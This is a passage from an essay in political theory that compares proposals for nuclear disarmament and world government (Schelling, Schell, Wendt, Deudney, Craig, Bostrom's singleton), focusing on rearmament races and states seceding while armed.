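Schelling (2009) thought a country could rebuild nuclear weapons very quickly after abolition. He wrote *A world without nuclear weapons?* in response to a new campaign for abolition led by Henry Kissinger and three other retired American statesmen. He pointed out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1939, and that the United States invented, built and used them before the war ended. The first two took about five years to make, but a country that had made them before might need only weeks.

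He therefore thought the useful question was how many weapons a country could make and how soon, and that asking whether it "has" the bomb was misleading. He compared this to Switzerland, which he said doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow if it decided to today.

Inspection would not remove this ability. Schelling said enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, or could lie at the bottom of a well, where the water would hide its radiation. Probably only a whistle-blower would reveal it. He believed a responsible government would keep such material available for a crisis, and would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same.

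If a major war seemed likely after disarmament, each government would hurry to rearm before the others. The first to finish might bomb its rivals' laboratories and demand surrender, or threaten to attack unless they let its inspectors search for their weapon stocks. Schelling expected disarmed states to keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for this reason, and thought any war could become a nuclear war.

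After disarmament, a small head start in rebuilding nuclear weapons would matter much more than it does now. Suppose two disarmed countries could each build ten warheads in eight weeks, and one started two weeks before the other. The first country would have the world's only nuclear weapons for two weeks. If both countries already had 200 warheads on submarines, ten more would change almost nothing.

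The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replies that Schelling overrates what a few bombs can do. It argues that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but that destroying cities doesn't win wars. In the American Civil War, General Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, the Confederate capital, but the war ended only when the Confederate armies faced certain defeat. The Center thinks great powers would never have agreed to disarm unless they had accepted this reasoning. That may be true of the leaders who sign the agreement, but their successors might think differently. A government could also doubt that a few bombs would win a war and still fear having none when its enemy had ten.

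Schelling suggested that states in this position might make a crash "rearmament agreement", under which they would all build small deterrent forces while the old disarmament inspectors watched. That could end the race safely, but the international force would then face armed members again. The force could prevent this by keeping a few warheads of its own, but that would again raise the question of who would control the only arsenal, a question that helped wreck the Baruch Plan in 1946.

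### When a member leaves with its weapons

Pavković compares several plans by asking what would happen under each if a member tried to leave. He takes the problem from the political theorist Luis Cabrera, who warned that a world government built quickly to protect people from nuclear war could cause frequent wars of secession and so endanger people who had been fairly safe before.

| Plan | Nuclear weapons | If a member leaves and is armed |
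|---|---|---|
| Yunker's federation | Members keep theirs | The federation lets it go |
| Etzioni's safety authority | The strongest states keep theirs | The authority uses force only if the member is weak |
| Schell's abolition | Nobody has any, but states may prepare to rebuild | Other states rebuild theirs |
| Wendt's world state | Nobody can use them independently | The world state punishes secession as a crime |
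| Deudney's republic | States disarm but can rebuild | Other members rebuild theirs |

The economist James Yunker would let members of his Federal Union of Democratic Nations keep their armed forces, including nuclear weapons, and leave whenever they liked. He hopes cooperation would in time make nuclear war between them almost unimaginable. His federation would not fight to keep a member, so it would not cause the wars Cabrera fears. But Pavković says Yunker achieves this by giving up the idea that a world state would make people safer from the start. The member states would still provide most of their own security, and people would live under the threat of nuclear war.

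A federation like Yunker's could still influence its members. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, left the European Union in 2020, and nobody proposed using force to stop it. The EU still got Britain to pay a settlement of tens of billions of pounds and accept checks on some goods moving from Great Britain to Northern Ireland, largely because Britain wanted a trade agreement. A federation can make demands without threatening violence, as long as a member would lose no more by complying than by leaving. It could not count on stopping a war that a member wanted more than its trade with the federation. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* points out that the EU could not prevent Britain from taking part in the Iraq war.

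The right to leave would also give members some protection if the federation became tyrannical. Immanuel Kant feared that a world state might become a tyranny that no outside power could remove. An armed member could leave Yunker's federation and take in refugees from the remaining members. Its own citizens would benefit only if their leaders were better than the federation's.

Yunker's federation might still end up fighting. Yunker would keep it out of members' internal wars for the first 30 or 40 years, but would let it intervene later to save lives. Pavković imagines a civil war in a member country between supporters and opponents of the federation. If the federation sent troops to stop the killing and the opponents fought them, it would be suppressing secession by force after all.

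Etzioni doesn't discuss states leaving his Global Safety Authority, but he justifies its use of lethal force by ranking everyone's right to live above national sovereignty. Pavković infers that the authority could use the same justification to stop a weak state from leaving. He objects that using force might start a nuclear war, which the moral ranking would not prevent. Exempting the strongest states reduces that danger but gives weaker states a reason to build arsenals large enough to make them too dangerous to disarm.

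Jonathan Schell's plan in *The Abolition* (1984) needs no central army. Under inspection, states would destroy their nuclear weapons but keep defences against them and the ability to rebuild the weapons within an agreed time. If one state rearmed, the others would too, and something like the present stand-off would return, so the first state would gain no military advantage.

Schell thus relies on the readiness to rebuild that Schelling feared. Whether it prevents a race to rearm or starts one depends on whether the factories could survive an attack, just as deterrence now depends on whether submarines can. The locations of inspected factories would be known, so a state that secretly made five warheads might be able to destroy its rivals' factories with them. The rivals' ability to rebuild would then protect nobody. Schell's defences would help, since they would need to stop only five warheads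 instead of thousands, but they would have to work the first time.

Even a state that accepted Schell's agreement in good faith might break it if it was losing a conventional war. Pavković doubts that the threat of a matching build-up would then deter its leaders. They might aim a few weapons at a single enemy's forces. This would not necessarily destroy the world, but it would put everyone in greater danger. Schell's plan doesn't remove this temptation because it leaves conventional armies in place.

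Wendt's world state would make all of humanity a single political community. National groups would have full recognition but no right to make war, and trying to recover that right by seceding would be a crime. Wendt admits that enforcement alone would bring only "temporary security". In the long run he relies on people feeling that they belong to the community, which would make them less likely to see other groups as enemies. Pavković replies that nationalists usually want self-government as well as recognition, and Wendt's state would deny them the right to decide how much self-government they have.

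Suppose a province of such a state gets control of ten warheads and announces that it is leaving. Keeping the province is worth 50 to the world state in taxes and trade. Sending in troops carries a 10 per cent risk of a retaliatory strike that would do 1,000 in damage. The expected loss from sending them is 100, so the world state should let the province go. But if other provinces would follow and bring back the danger of nuclear war between states, preventing the first departure might be worth 500, in which case the world state should send in the troops. The more a world government does to keep people safe, the greater the risk of nuclear war it can justify to prevent its own collapse.

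### Deudney's republic and Craig's reply

*Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024) begins with the danger that a large nuclear war could make humanity extinct. In *Bounding Power* (2007), Deudney proposed replacing the present system with a federal republic whose members restrain one another. He thinks a conventional world state would be too dangerous, because governments can kill their own people as well as protect them, and nobody could escape a world government.

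He also thinks such a state is unnecessary. Governments need large armies mainly because of foreign enemies, and they often use foreign threats to justify high taxes, conscription and the suppression of dissent. A world government would have no foreign enemies, so its members could leave it too weak to oppress them. He borrows from Schell the idea that the members' ability to rebuild nuclear weapons would discourage any of them from cheating.

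Deudney takes much of his inspiration from the early United States, which he calls the "Philadelphian system". The states kept their own militias and the federal army was small. When South Carolina declared a federal tariff void in 1832, Congress authorised the president to use force but also lowered the tariff, and South Carolina backed down. But the system ended in civil war in 1861, as eleven states tried to secede. A similar failure among countries that could rebuild nuclear weapons within weeks would be far more dangerous.

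Craig objects that Deudney's republic would never include all the nuclear powers. He argues that only the United States has the resources to establish a liberal world order, so Russia and China would see Deudney's proposal as a plan for American domination. If they stayed out and kept their weapons, the republic would have foreign enemies and so would need a large army under central control, which Deudney wanted to avoid.

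Craig considers two ways to bring Russia and China into the republic. Its supporters could wait for both countries to become liberal, but that might never happen, and Deudney thinks the nuclear danger is urgent. Or the United States could try to gain such nuclear superiority that Russia and China had to join or face defeat. That would risk the war Deudney wants to prevent, and success would produce an American world state instead of a republic of mutual restraint. In a later paper Deudney describes an arms control regime on which even the strongest states would depend for their security. Craig doubts that the United States would disarm if Russian and Chinese officials ran that regime, and he is surely right.

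The same question is a problem for Craig's own world state, which would have to take possession of every country's nuclear weapons. He concludes that the great powers must create it by compromise, but each would have to trust the others during the handover. Craig recounts that Hans Morgenthau, one of the best-known realist scholars of the Cold War, had run into this problem by 1960. Morgenthau believed that only a world state could end the nuclear danger, but that the superpowers would have to settle their contest for power before either would disarm. He saw only two quicker ways, American surrender or a war of conquest, and he rejected both.

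The philosopher Francis Cheneval proposes to make the agreement easier by placing only nuclear weapons under a supranational body and leaving everything else to the states. A government might accept this more readily than a full world state because it would keep its taxes, courts and ordinary army. But it would still have to give up the weapons that let it refuse later demands, and trust the body not to make such demands.

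### Ruling by agreement alone

Bostrom's two kinds of singleton without a central office appear to avoid the problem of force. If everyone who held the weapons shared the same basic values, they might coordinate without threats. The premise that ruling rests on force would be false for such a singleton, and its members' warheads would not matter as long as they agreed.

However, shared values don't settle every dispute. Two governments may both want to prevent epidemics and still disagree about which of them should close its laboratories, or one may suspect the other of cheating. They would need a way to decide, and the loser would have to accept the decision even though it had the weapons to refuse.

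The values would also have to last. Suppose nine holders each have a 1 per cent chance every year of getting a leader who rejects the common values. Over fifty years, the chance that at least one does is about 99 per cent. For the agreement to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting that long, each holder's annual chance would have to be about one in 4,300, and few political beliefs have been that stable in even one country.

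A self-enforcing moral code can tolerate some disagreement, because members have a selfish reason to follow it. If a member gains 30 from cooperating with the others and loses 10 by obeying the code, it will obey even if its leaders no longer believe in the code. The others can punish a breach by ending their cooperation, which is much less likely to provoke retaliation than sending troops. They would also have to exclude any member that kept trading with the offender, since each would otherwise prefer to leave the punishment to others.

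This would work poorly against a leader who cared more about a cause than about trade. He might accept the loss of 20 and keep the warheads. The others could tolerate that if he only wanted to be left alone, but if he attacked a neighbour, they would have to risk retaliation or let him continue. Bostrom's code also works only if members can monitor one another, which would be difficult if a bomb's worth of plutonium can fit in a freezer.

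If one armed member of a world government stops agreeing with the others, it still has its weapons, and the others can no longer rely on its restraint. On a strict reading of Bostrom's definition, the members had never formed a singleton and had only been lucky that no threat arose. If the definition allows them to prevent threats by maintaining agreement, they need a way to maintain it that will also work on a future leader who doesn't want to agree.

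Bostrom suggests that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable. Mind control would prevent a leader from changing his mind, but it would replace his consent and coerce him more deeply than any army could. Reliable lie detection, which he also mentions, would be less intrusive. Leaders could take regular tests to show that they still accepted the common values. A leader who no longer did could refuse the test, and the others would then know something was wrong but would have no safe way to make him take it.
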